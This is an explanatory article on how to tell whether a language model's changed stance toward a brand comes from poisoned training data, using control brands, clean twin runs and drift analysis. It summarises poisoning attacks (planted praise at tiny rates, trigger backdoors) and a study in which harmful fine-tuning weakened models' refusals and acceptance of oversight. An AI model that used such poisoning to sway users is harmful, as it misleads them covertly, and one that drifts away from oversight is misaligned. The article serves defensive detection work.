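# Attributing a Language Model's Change of Stance to Poisoned Training Data: Control Entities and Counterfactual Training Runs

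## What must be ruled out before poisoning explains a change of stance

Data poisoning means planting text where a language model's developers will collect it for training, in order to make the model behave in a particular way. Some poisoners want to change the opinions a model expresses. For example, a company, or an agency working for it, may cover the web with praise for a product or complaints about a competitor, hoping that chatbots will repeat the sentiment to their users. The target entity is the brand, product, person or institution that the planted text is about. A model's stance towards that entity is how favourably the model speaks of it, or how often the model prefers it to a rival, when the prompt is neutral.

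Suppose a developer updates a model, and the new version recommends one printer brand more often than the old version did. An investigator then finds planted praise for that brand in the new training data. The rise could still have another cause. Further training changes stances even without interference, two training runs on the same data can produce models with different stances, and measurements of stance are noisy.

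### The stages of training

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random. The training program takes a batch of passages, measures how badly the model predicted them, adjusts the weights slightly to improve those predictions, then repeats this with the next batch.

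Pretraining is this procedure at full scale, over billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web and too many to check by hand. Continued pretraining runs the same procedure on an existing model, typically to bring it up to date. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) warn in *Layer of Truth* that the newer collections inevitably mix verified facts with error and coordinated misinformation. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, preference optimisation teaches it which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some check.

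*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, "mid-trained" on a further 50 billion, and then post-trained with fine-tuning, preference optimisation and two rounds of reinforcement learning. Any planted web text would enter in the early stages, so the later stages would change the model further before anyone used it.

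Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Banaei and colleagues saved one every 1,000 updates, for a total of 24 over the mid-training stage. Each run also has a random seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. In pretraining, the seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model reads the data (*PolyPythias*, 2025). A run that continues from an existing checkpoint starts with that checkpoint's weights, so its seed determines only the order of the data.

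Much of the research on poisoning concerns secret triggers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that included 0.1% planted text. In one of their attacks, a trigger string in the prompt made the model produce gibberish, while prompts without it got answers indistinguishable from a clean model's. Once a trigger is known, attribution is easy, because investigators can ask the same model the same question with and without the string. Untriggered poisoning shifts the answers for every user. For example, a model may come to call HP printers better than Epson ones no matter who asks, which Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation. No prompt removes the effect of the planted text, so the comparison has to come from something other than the poisoned model's answers about the target.

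Poisoning may involve very little text. The poison rate is the share of training tokens that come from planted text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. In a training stage of 50 billion tokens, the lowest rate amounts to half a million tokens, or about the length of a few novels.

### Three ways to score a stance

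One method never asks the model to write anything. Take a question *x* about printers and two answers that are identical except that the names have changed places: "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson", and the reverse. The model assigns each answer a log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. The quantity of interest is the gap:

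$$d = \log p(y_{\text{HP}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{Epson}} \mid x)$$

If *d* is positive, the model leans towards HP on that question. Zhang and colleagues used this test on product pairs, and Graf and colleagues adopted it for Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one side, put 40 into the training data, and held out 20 for testing. Their score runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% is a full lean towards the entity the planted text favours.

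A score of 50% here means that the model favors the target and its rival equally over the whole set of questions. It may be close to indifferent on each question, or it may strongly favor one on reliability and the other on price. An unpoisoned model need not score 50%, and those in Graf and colleagues' experiment scored between 51.3% and 56.5%. Their smallest model scored 58.3% at the lowest poison rate, which is more than eight points above an even split but only three above its unpoisoned counterpart.

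Scoring by log-probability takes little compute and needs no sampling, but it measures the probability of sentences that someone else wrote. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared brand choices scored this way with choices the models wrote out. The two mostly agreed, though in one of three open models the written choices shifted at a later training stage than the log-probabilities did.

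Instead, two models can answer the same question while a third model, the judge, compares their whole answers and picks one. *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base models this way, and expresses the results as deviations from what equal performance would give. To measure stance, the judge has to pick the answer more favourable to the target rather than the better answer.

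A score of 50% now means that the judge found neither model more favourable to HP than the other. Two models that both praise HP effusively would score 50%, as would two that both disparage it. If the two models are the versions before and after an update, 50% means no change. The swapped-name score instead compares two entities within one model, so a single score measures that model's stance at one point rather than a change.

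Judges also have habits of their own. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested three judge models on 1,120 pairs of answers and then reversed the order of each pair. In that 2025 study, the verdict failed to reverse accordingly in 25.3% of cases for the steadiest judge and 76.2% for the least steady. The usual remedy is to run every comparison both ways. If $p_{AB}$ is the judge's probability of preferring A's answer when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ its probability of preferring B's when B comes first, then

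$$\tilde p_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_{AB} + (1 - p_{BA})\right]$$

removes the advantage of position, at the price of two calls to the judge per comparison, as *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) notes. Order is not the only distraction. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also tests for a pull towards longer answers and for a pull towards answers from related models, and it found the latter in most pairings.

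A model's stance toward an entity can be rated on an absolute scale, without comparison to a rival entity or a second model. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in response to neutral prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then rated the writer's attitude toward the figure on five steps from very negative to very positive, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) uses a coarser scale, labeling texts −1, 0 or 1 and averaging over many of them. In a poisoning study, having a model rate its own descriptions would make the ratings hard to compare, because any change to the model that alters its descriptions also alters how it rates them. One fixed rater should score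 the texts from before and after the change.

All three scores depend on the wording of the question. Across 102 models and 42 product categories, Parikh found that a model asked to name a brand gave its usual answer 89% of the time. When asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, it chose that brand only 31% of the time. For running shoes, most models name Nike when asked for a brand but pick Brooks when asked for a recommendation. An investigator who asked one question before an update and the other after it would see a large change in the answers even if the model had not changed.

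### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

With a score fixed, the quantity to be found has a short definition. It is the target's stance after poisoned training, minus the stance that the same model would have had at the same point without the poison. Statisticians write this in the notation of potential outcomes, which gives a symbol to each result that could have occurred. Let $Y_T(1)$ be the stance at checkpoint *T* if the training data contain the poison, and $Y_T(0)$ the stance at that checkpoint if they do not. The poison effect is

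$$\tau = Y_T(1) - Y_T(0)$$

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) defines memorisation in the same form, as a model's ability to predict a passage after training on it, minus its ability to predict that passage had it never trained on it. Only one of these can be observed, because the passage was either in the training data or not. For a poisoned model, we can measure $Y_T(1)$, but measuring $Y_T(0)$ would require a model trained without the planted text, which does not exist. More prompting of the poisoned model will not reveal $Y_T(0)$, because the planted text has already altered the weights that produce every answer. Lesci and colleagues cite Holland (1986) for the name of this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

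People assume a value for $Y_T(0)$, the stance the model would have after clean training, without noticing. If they attribute the whole before-and-after change to poisoning, they are using the old stance as $Y_T(0)$, which is right only if clean training would have left the stance unchanged. Attributing eight points of a 58% score to poisoning assumes instead that a clean model would be neutral, at 50%.

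A developer can learn what a model would have become without the suspect data by running the training again, but this takes full control of the data, its order and the arithmetic. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models of 124 million parameters, in sets that shared a seed and were identical to the last bit through step 199. At step 200 they replaced one row of a 256-row batch. Everything else was deterministic, so any later difference within a set came from that row. An outsider with access only to a finished commercial model has none of this control and must estimate what the model would otherwise have become.

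### Four parts of an observed change

Let $Y_0$ be the stance before the poison, *s* the seed of the run in question, and $\bar Y_T(0)$ the average stance that many clean runs with different seeds would reach. Let $e_0$ and $e_T$ be the errors in the two measurements. The measured change then splits exactly:

$$\text{measured change} = \underbrace{Y_T(1,s) - Y_T(0,s)}_{\text{poison effect}} + \underbrace{\bar Y_T(0) - Y_0}_{\text{general drift}} + \underbrace{Y_T(0,s) - \bar Y_T(0)}_{\text{run noise}} + \underbrace{e_T - e_0}_{\text{measurement noise}}$$

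Suppose a printer brand scores 54% before an update and 66% after it, and the investigator sees only this 12-point rise. Without the poison, training runs would have reached 60% on average, so drift accounts for 6 points. This particular run would have reached 61% without the poison, so training noise accounts for 1 more. The true stance after poisoning is 65%, so the poison accounts for 4. The test overstates that stance by 1 point because of measurement noise.

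The starting value $Y_0$ comes from a holdout checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it was trained on any poison. Without one, nobody can tell whether the stance changed, since the model may have favoured the brand since its first pretraining. But the checkpoint does not measure general drift, which can be large. In the three open models that Parikh followed, preference optimisation on data that hardly mentioned brands moved brand picks by 11 to 24 points. One way to estimate drift is to use control entities, which are similar brands that the planted text does not target. Their change over the same period is used to estimate how much the target would have changed without the poison. This works only if the poison has not moved the controls too. Banaei and colleagues compared a training run containing inserted documents with an otherwise matching run, and found that the model trained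 on those documents also became better at predicting scientific papers that had not been inserted in either run.

A clean twin is a training run identical to the poisoned one except that other text replaces the poison. It accounts for drift more directly than control entities do, because it includes any drift specific to the target. Using the same seed for both runs also removes much of the random variation between them.

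Repeated training runs with different random seeds show how large a change chance alone can produce. *PolyPythias* reports highly consistent training across 50 pretraining runs of small models, with a few outliers. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly by seed in models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when all of them read the data in the same order. Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order seems to help little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss (the model's prediction error) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. None of these results measures stance, where the noise may well be worse. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that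 models with different seeds agree less reliably on rare tokens and content words, and the name of a minor brand is both.

Ruling out measurement noise requires repeating both the prompts and the judgements. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a judge that scored the same 300 conversations under two versions of its instructions and gave the same verdict on 92%. Other judges agreed with that judge on only 77% to 90%. The judge and its instructions should therefore stay the same throughout, and the conclusion should rest on many questions.

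Averaging does not remove every error, though. If the judge always adds three points to HP, the error cancels when the score before the update is subtracted from the score after it. But if the judge favors long answers and the update has made the model wordier, HP's score will rise with no change of stance, however many prompts are averaged. Control entities can expose this error, because the scores for Canon and Brother would rise too.

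## How stances change when nothing has been poisoned

Training without any poison can cause a general drift larger than a real poison effect. Commercial models also drift while their names stay the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, one model under the same identifier still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four fifths as strongly. The models that replaced retired ones also kept the preference, though its size changed. Outsiders cannot see what the provider altered. Open models are more informative because some developers release a checkpoint from each stage of training.

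### Brand picks that changed without brand data

Parikh surveyed models with four questions in each of 42 product categories. In three of them, the model had to name, choose or recommend a brand and reply with the name only. In the fourth, Parikh asked for a recommendation and then, in the same conversation, "Which one would you pick?" The most common answer across all models differed from the answer to the naming question in 6 categories for "choose", 16 for "recommend" and 26 for the final pick. Models mostly name the market leader but pick something smaller or more specialised. For example, the answer changes from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal.

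To find out when in training this gap opens, Parikh followed three open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. Each has a checkpoint after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. At every checkpoint, Parikh gave the model a list of three brands: the one that models usually name, the one they usually pick, and another that they recommend. Parikh started the model's reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand came next. Every list appeared in both orders, because untuned models favour whichever brand comes first. The score is the picked brand's share of the combined probability of the picked and named brands, averaged over the 26 categories in which the two differ.

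| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimisation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

The shares then changed little during reinforcement learning. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the lowest poison rate moved the smallest model by only about three points. The two studies score preference differently, but drift as large as the earlier change could easily hide a poisoning effect that small, or be mistaken for a much larger one.

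The preference data do not obviously explain the change. Parikh searched them for requests for advice in the 26 categories and noted the first brand in each answer. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3, the picked brand was the first one named in three preferred answers and one rejected answer. If someone had planted a few hundred passages praising Firefox in the same update, a search of the data would have found them, and they would have appeared to cause Firefox's entire rise.

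The same thing happened with choices other than brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge training answers pass on their own preferences. Tulu 3, whose preference data had a single judge, GPT-4o, provides some support for this. Where GPT-4o's favourite brand differed from that of Tulu's base model, preference optimisation moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's (90% interval 2 to 14). However, Parikh tested a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. A looser version of the test on the two OLMo models, whose data had no single judge, found no clear movement either way, so the cause is still uncertain.

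In all three models, the less obvious a brand was at the start, the more it tended to rise during preference optimisation. For each brand in the 42 categories, Parikh compared its log-probability when the pretrained model was asked to name a brand with its later rise when the question asked for a recommendation. The correlations were −0.16, −0.14 and −0.23, and each interval lay below zero. The tendency is weak, since the squared correlations mean that initial obviousness accounts for only 2% to 5% of the variation between brands. There were also exceptions in the 16 categories where models go on to pick the brand they name, as that brand's share did not fall.

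Parikh lists several limits. The questions are short and include no personal context, and the three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. The scoring method also matters. In one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, written choices shifted later than log-probabilities. When the model picked from lists of its own recommendations, the written choices also shifted less than the log-probabilities did. The picked brand's share of written answers rose from 34% after supervised fine-tuning to 36% after preference optimisation and 42% after reinforcement learning. Measured by log-probabilities, the share went from 37% to 51% to 50%.

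### Political stances and ordinary training data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked stances on political and social questions through post-training. They started from four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved checkpoints during training. The models answered 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these estimates gives each topic an average probability for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages over a training stage, and drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the average comes close to its highest or lowest value.

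Supervised fine-tuning produced large drifts very early. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of the stage. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its neutrality barely changed, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to change its stance on immigration. But among the examples relevant to the 11 topics, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, many of them refusals, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Two developers who start from the same model can therefore see different drifts, and an estimate from one model's training is a poor guide to another's.

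A modest lean in the training data can also become a bigger lean in the model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100%. When the models answered without reasoning first, their answers to the training questions were more lopsided than the data. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

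Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on standard datasets does little to alter stances. They attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style. In Parikh's study, by contrast, preference optimisation changed the picks, while supervised fine-tuning mostly did not. The two studies used different data and asked about different things, which may explain the disagreement. Still, the picks in Parikh's study changed even though the data had almost no brand comparisons, so a small value gap does not guarantee small drift.

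Some of the drifts that Bhatia and colleagues regard as low would also matter considerably in a poisoning case. They compared three preference-optimisation algorithms on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO, which trains a separate model to reward good answers, and by 0.01 under DPO, which learns directly from the preference pairs. It rose by 0.27 under SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. An investigator who knows only that an update included some preference optimisation cannot tell which of these changes to expect.

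### How much apparent drift is noise

An investigator has to know whether a stance changed before asking what caused the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied this question for dispositions, which are tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or turning down chances to gain power. Comparing a model's dispositions before and after training poses the same problem as comparing its stances towards an entity. The paper tested Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason at length before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. The prompts were 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about acceptance of human oversight, each in six paraphrases, plus 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified the replies.

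Kaplan began with a null test, in which every version of a model answered the whole set twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the differences on self-interest averaged 0.6 percentage points, but a typical one was about 3 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. A test of this size will therefore often show a shift of about 3 points even when the model has not changed.

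Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons Kaplan broke down, so adding questions improves precision more than improving the classifier. With 30 questions, the test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, which varied little because it gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, the smallest detectable drift was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable drift would take four times as many questions. Hardware also added variation, and readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

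Turning reasoning on or off made a far larger difference. Qwen's self-interest score was worse after training on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice, by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. A before-and-after comparison has to keep such settings the same.

Precision alone does not distinguish one cause of drift from another. To separate the causes, Kaplan fine-tuned each model on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers, and again on the same questions with some or all of the answers replaced by subtly harmful ones, keeping the amount of training and its settings the same. Kaplan used the model trained on correct answers as the baseline instead of the untouched model, so the comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

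The choice of baseline matters because training on correct advice also changed the models. With reasoning on, the untouched Qwen refused 87.1% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% after training on correct advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. Harmful advice seems to have lowered refusals by 24.8 points relative to the untouched model, but the drop is 16.3 points relative to the correct-advice model. The other 8.5 points come from fine-tuning itself or from noise, since a drop of that size is within the noise of a 35-question test. The effect of correct advice was clearer in other settings, where it reduced refusals by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, though Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance and calls them exploratory.

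Drift can also run opposite to the effect of bad data, in which case ignoring it understates that effect. With reasoning off, Qwen gave the desired answer on self-interest 82.8% of the time before any fine-tuning, 87.8% after fine-tuning on correct advice and 44.8% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Harmful advice therefore lowered the rate by 38 points compared with the original model, and by 43 points compared with the model trained on correct advice. The five-point gain from correct advice is doubtful, though, because it faded when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

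Averaging a model's scores on different dispositions can hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, training on harmful advice moved the overall score by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, even though the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points. An investigator could similarly miss a change in a model's attitude to a company by averaging its attitudes to the company's prices, safety record and treatment of staff.

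### Three shapes of drift

Training on correct advice is a comparison between two runs. An outsider usually has just one, and has to estimate drift from control entities in the same model. A control entity removes only the drift that it shares with the target, so it matters how drift is distributed over entities. A simple model makes this concrete. Let $k(i)$ be the category of entity *i* and $S_i$ its starting position, meaning how obvious or well regarded it was before the training in question. Its drift is

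$$D_i = g + c_{k(i)} + f(S_i) + u_i$$

Here *g* is drift common to all entities, $c_{k(i)}$ is drift common to the category, $f(S_i)$ is drift that depends on where the entity started, and $u_i$ is whatever remains peculiar to that entity. Subtracting the drift of a control *j* from that of a target *i* leaves

$$D_i - D_j = \left[c_{k(i)} - c_{k(j)}\right] + \left[f(S_i) - f(S_j)\right] + \left[u_i - u_j\right]$$

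**Drift shared by all entities** cancels when the target is compared with any control entity measured on the same scale, even one from an unrelated category. A model may become warmer or more evasive about everything, as when training on WildChat made Bhatia and colleagues' models more neutral across topics. Scores that already compare the target with a rival hardly need a control for this purpose, because extra warmth towards both HP and Epson, for example, cancels within the score.

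**Drift shared within a category** cancels out only if the control belongs to the same category as the target. Training may make a model more favorable to electric cars in general, and ordinary Chinese-language text may shift its stance on many Chinese institutions at once. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 but support for abortion by only 0.11. Using abortion as the control for climate change would leave 0.16 of drift unexplained, which an investigator might attribute to poisoning.

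Subtracting the control's change from the target's may not remove drift that depends on the starting position, even when the two are close rivals. Parikh's negative correlations are one example of such drift. Among browsers, preference optimisation would tend to favour Firefox over Chrome, the more obvious choice. If Firefox is the target and Chrome the control, subtraction increases the error because it adds Chrome's loss to Firefox's gain.

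Liu and colleagues deliberately produced a much stronger dependence. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions. For each copy, they took the answers that matched either party's majority and calculated the share that matched the Democratic one. These scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on evenly balanced data, brought all eleven scores close to 0.5, while DPO on balanced data left them near their values after the first round.

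These were eleven versions of a model, not eleven entities within one, but suppose that brands behave the same way. Under the second round of fine-tuning, a target that started at 0.9 would fall by about 0.4, while a control that started at 0.5 would not change. Subtracting the control's change from the target's would leave the whole fall, which would look like hostile poisoning. Under DPO, the same pair of entities would not produce this false sign of poisoning.

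Training may also strengthen a model's existing leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the stance of OLMo 3 7B on eight policy issues at successive stages of training. The stances kept the same direction throughout but were weaker in the pretrained model than in later stages. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because pretrained models follow instructions poorly and answer inconsistently. If the effect is real, a model's positive stances towards entities become more positive with further training and its negative ones more negative, rather than both moving towards the middle.

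Starting-point drift is the hardest of the three to remove, partly because its direction depends on the training method and the data, so no standard correction works. Good controls are also scarce, because the leading brand in a category has no equal there and a brand from another category introduces category drift. The natural remedy is to match the target and controls on starting position, but "position" can mean different things. Parikh's correlation concerns how readily a model names a brand, which can differ widely between two brands with the same favourability score. Little-known brands also have good reason to plant praise for themselves, yet they tended to rise in Parikh's study without any planting.

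That leaves $u_i$, the drift peculiar to one entity. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) gives some idea of how much of this drift an average can hide. It measured how often models abandon an answer when a user disagrees, over 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Between the pretrained and the released model, the average rate typically changed by 0.11, up or down. But post-training largely changed which questions a model gave way on most, and the new pattern depended on the training route. For Tulu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference optimisation to predict the released model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling trained from the same base by another route removed 19%.

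If brands behave like those questions, the average stance towards a set of controls could stay the same while the stance towards the target changed a lot, even without poisoning. Adding more controls averages out their individual drifts but doesn't remove the target's own drift from the estimate.

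## Choosing the comparison entities

The ideal control for a printer brand is another brand whose stance would have changed by the same amount if nobody had planted anything. Nobody can check this directly, so investigators look for brands that resemble the target in whatever is likely to affect drift. They work in this order:

1. List every entity of the same kind as the target.
2. Count how often each one appears in the training corpus, the text that the model learned from.
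3. Score each one's stance on the holdout checkpoint, with the same questions and judge that will score the later model.
4. Remove every entity that the planted text names.
5. Keep the candidates that fall within stated limits of the target, such as half to twice as many mentions and a baseline stance within five points.
6. Write down the final list, and any weights, before scoring the model after the update.

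Excluding the entities named in the poison often rules out the best candidates. Graf and colleagues planted passages that praise Citroen by comparing it with Renault, and Boeing by comparing it with Airbus. Renault and Airbus would otherwise have been the obvious controls. Even a rival that the poison never names may be affected, as discussed in a later section.

The comparison set should also exclude entities whose names closely resemble the target's. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and then retested true facts about connected entities. The models got about 35% of these wrong when the two entities' names had little in common, but 63.5% when the names were at least 80% alike. Such pairs made up under 1% of the total, so excluding them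 removes few candidates.

### Counting mentions

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. An n-gram index gives the number of times any such run occurs in a corpus without searching the whole text each time. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one built on a suffix array, a list of positions in the text sorted so that all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. A single machine can index 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. Finding and counting a phrase's occurrences then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is.

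Searching for a single string rarely finds every mention of a brand. HP is also called Hewlett-Packard, and many people write about a LaserJet without naming the company. Parikh mapped variant spellings and product names to a single brand, and Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, merged such variants by hand. The rule has to be the same for every candidate, because counting product names for the target alone would make it look more famous than its controls. When one name contains another, adding their counts includes some mentions twice, since every "Canon Inc." is already in the count for "Canon".

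Other names occur mostly in unrelated senses. "Apple" is also a fruit, and "Brother", the name of a printer maker, is also a common noun. Since the index gives the position of each occurrence, an investigator can draw 200 passages at random and read them. If 130 concern the company, the raw count times 0.65 is a fair estimate of how often the company is mentioned. The margin of error is about 10%, which is precise enough when a comparison entity's count must be between half and twice the target's. A less laborious method is to count a name only when a word that indicates the intended sense appears nearby. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* when they counted how often an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other.

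The count should exclude the planted text, which would otherwise inflate the target's apparent fame and match it to better-known brands. The training corpora of commercial models are mostly secret, so investigators need a substitute for the count. Monaco and colleagues used the logarithm of a brand's average monthly Google searches over a year. If the holdout checkpoint's probabilities are available, investigators can instead measure how likely it is to produce the brand's name when asked for a brand of that kind.

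### What the controls should have in common with the target

**Frequency** matters because a model's stance may be weaker on a name that rarely appears in its training data, so ordinary text shifts it more. If so, controls more famous than the target will drift too little, and the investigator will attribute the target's remaining drift to the poison.

The evidence for this is mixed. Du and colleagues asked models questions about real and invented entities, put a statement before each question, and measured how far the statement shifted the answer probabilities. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real entities shifted significantly less than answers about invented ones on 73 of 122 kinds of open question and 61 of 122 kinds of yes-or-no question. Answers also shifted less for entities that had appeared more often with their answers in the training data, though the correlation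 was only −0.23. But these statements were in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the reverse when the weights did change. In all four models, fine-tuning on a false fact spoiled popular facts more often than obscure ones. They measured a fact's popularity by how many other facts in their collection had the same answer, and they tested only facts that the model had answered correctly beforehand, which excludes the obscure ones it had never learned. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) taught models the identifiers of biomedical terms and found that fine-tuning worked poorly for both very rare and very common terms.

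None of these experiments measured stance, and their results differ on the direction of the effect. An investigator therefore cannot use a formula to correct for a mismatch in frequency, and should set limits both above and below the target's count. It also helps to record the probability the model assigns to each name. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that after a model was trained on one text linking vermilion with joy, it described human skin as vermilion. Among the measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability correlated most robustly with this kind of spread.

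**Baseline stance** matters because drift can depend on where an entity starts, as the previous section described. The scale is also bounded, so a brand that the model already prefers in 95% of comparisons can gain at most five percentage points, however much its reputation improves.

Control entities should come from the same narrow **category** that the questions name. In Parikh's survey, Nike lost the final pick to Brooks among running shoes but to New Balance among sneakers, and Starbucks lost to Stumptown among coffee brands but to Peet's among coffee chains. If the questions are about running shoes, a control for Nike therefore has to be another running shoe brand, and "clothing companies" would be too broad a category.

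**Language** can change how strongly a model prefers a brand. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) made models choose between a real skincare brand and an invented one with a slightly better customer rating. Claude Sonnet chose the invented brand 11% of the time in English but 22% over English and Chinese together, so it must have chosen it more often in Chinese. Graf and colleagues also suggest that a poisoner could more easily saturate a language with little text on the web. If the poison and the questions are in Polish, the comparison brands should have about as many Polish mentions as the target brand, so a brand with 40,000 mentions in English is a poor match for one with 40,000 in Polish.

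**News events can change a model's stance towards one brand without affecting its competitors.** If the new training data cover a year in which one printer maker recalled a product, the model's stance towards that maker will probably become less favourable even without poisoning. Using that maker as a control would then make the target appear to have gained. If the maker is the target, the recall will look like hostile poisoning unless a control had similar trouble. Monthly counts of mentions in the new data, excluding the planted text, will show most such events as spikes.

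*Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* (2020) treats this as a general problem of outside events that affect one group more than another. It favours matching on traits that predict how the outcome will change. Matching on the level of the outcome carries a separate risk, described below.

### An invented example

Tarnwick and the other brands in the table are invented vacuum cleaner makers. Tarnwick has 40,000 mentions in the training corpus and a baseline stance of 54%. A comparison brand must have between half and twice as many mentions (20,000 to 80,000) and a baseline stance within five percentage points of Tarnwick's (49% to 59%).

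| Candidate | Mentions | Baseline stance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel | 52,000 | 56% | Keep |
| Quenby | 31,000 | 51% | Keep |
| Bellgrove | 25,000 | 58% | Keep |
| Pendrake | 44,000 | 55% | Drop: the planted text names it |
| Varrow | 47,000 | 52% | Drop: product recall during the period |
| Luxmere | 900,000 | 53% | Drop: too famous |
| Hoddle | 38,000 | 71% | Drop: baseline stance too high |

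Nearest-neighbour matching takes the single candidate most like the target. To combine the two measures, divide each difference by its limit. If $n_j$ is the number of mentions of candidate *j*, $s_j$ its baseline stance, and *T* stands for Tarnwick, the distance is

$$d_j = \sqrt{\left(\log_2\frac{n_j}{n_T}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_j - s_T}{5}\right)^2}$$

With the logarithm, having half as many mentions adds as much distance as having twice as many. The distances are 0.55 for Ostrel, 0.70 for Quenby and 1.05 for Bellgrove, so Ostrel becomes the control.

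A synthetic control is a weighted blend of several candidates. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and the investigator chooses them so that the blend resembles the target before the treatment. As Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, set it out, the weights $w_k$ should satisfy

$$Y_{T,t} \approx \sum_k w_k Y_{k,t}$$

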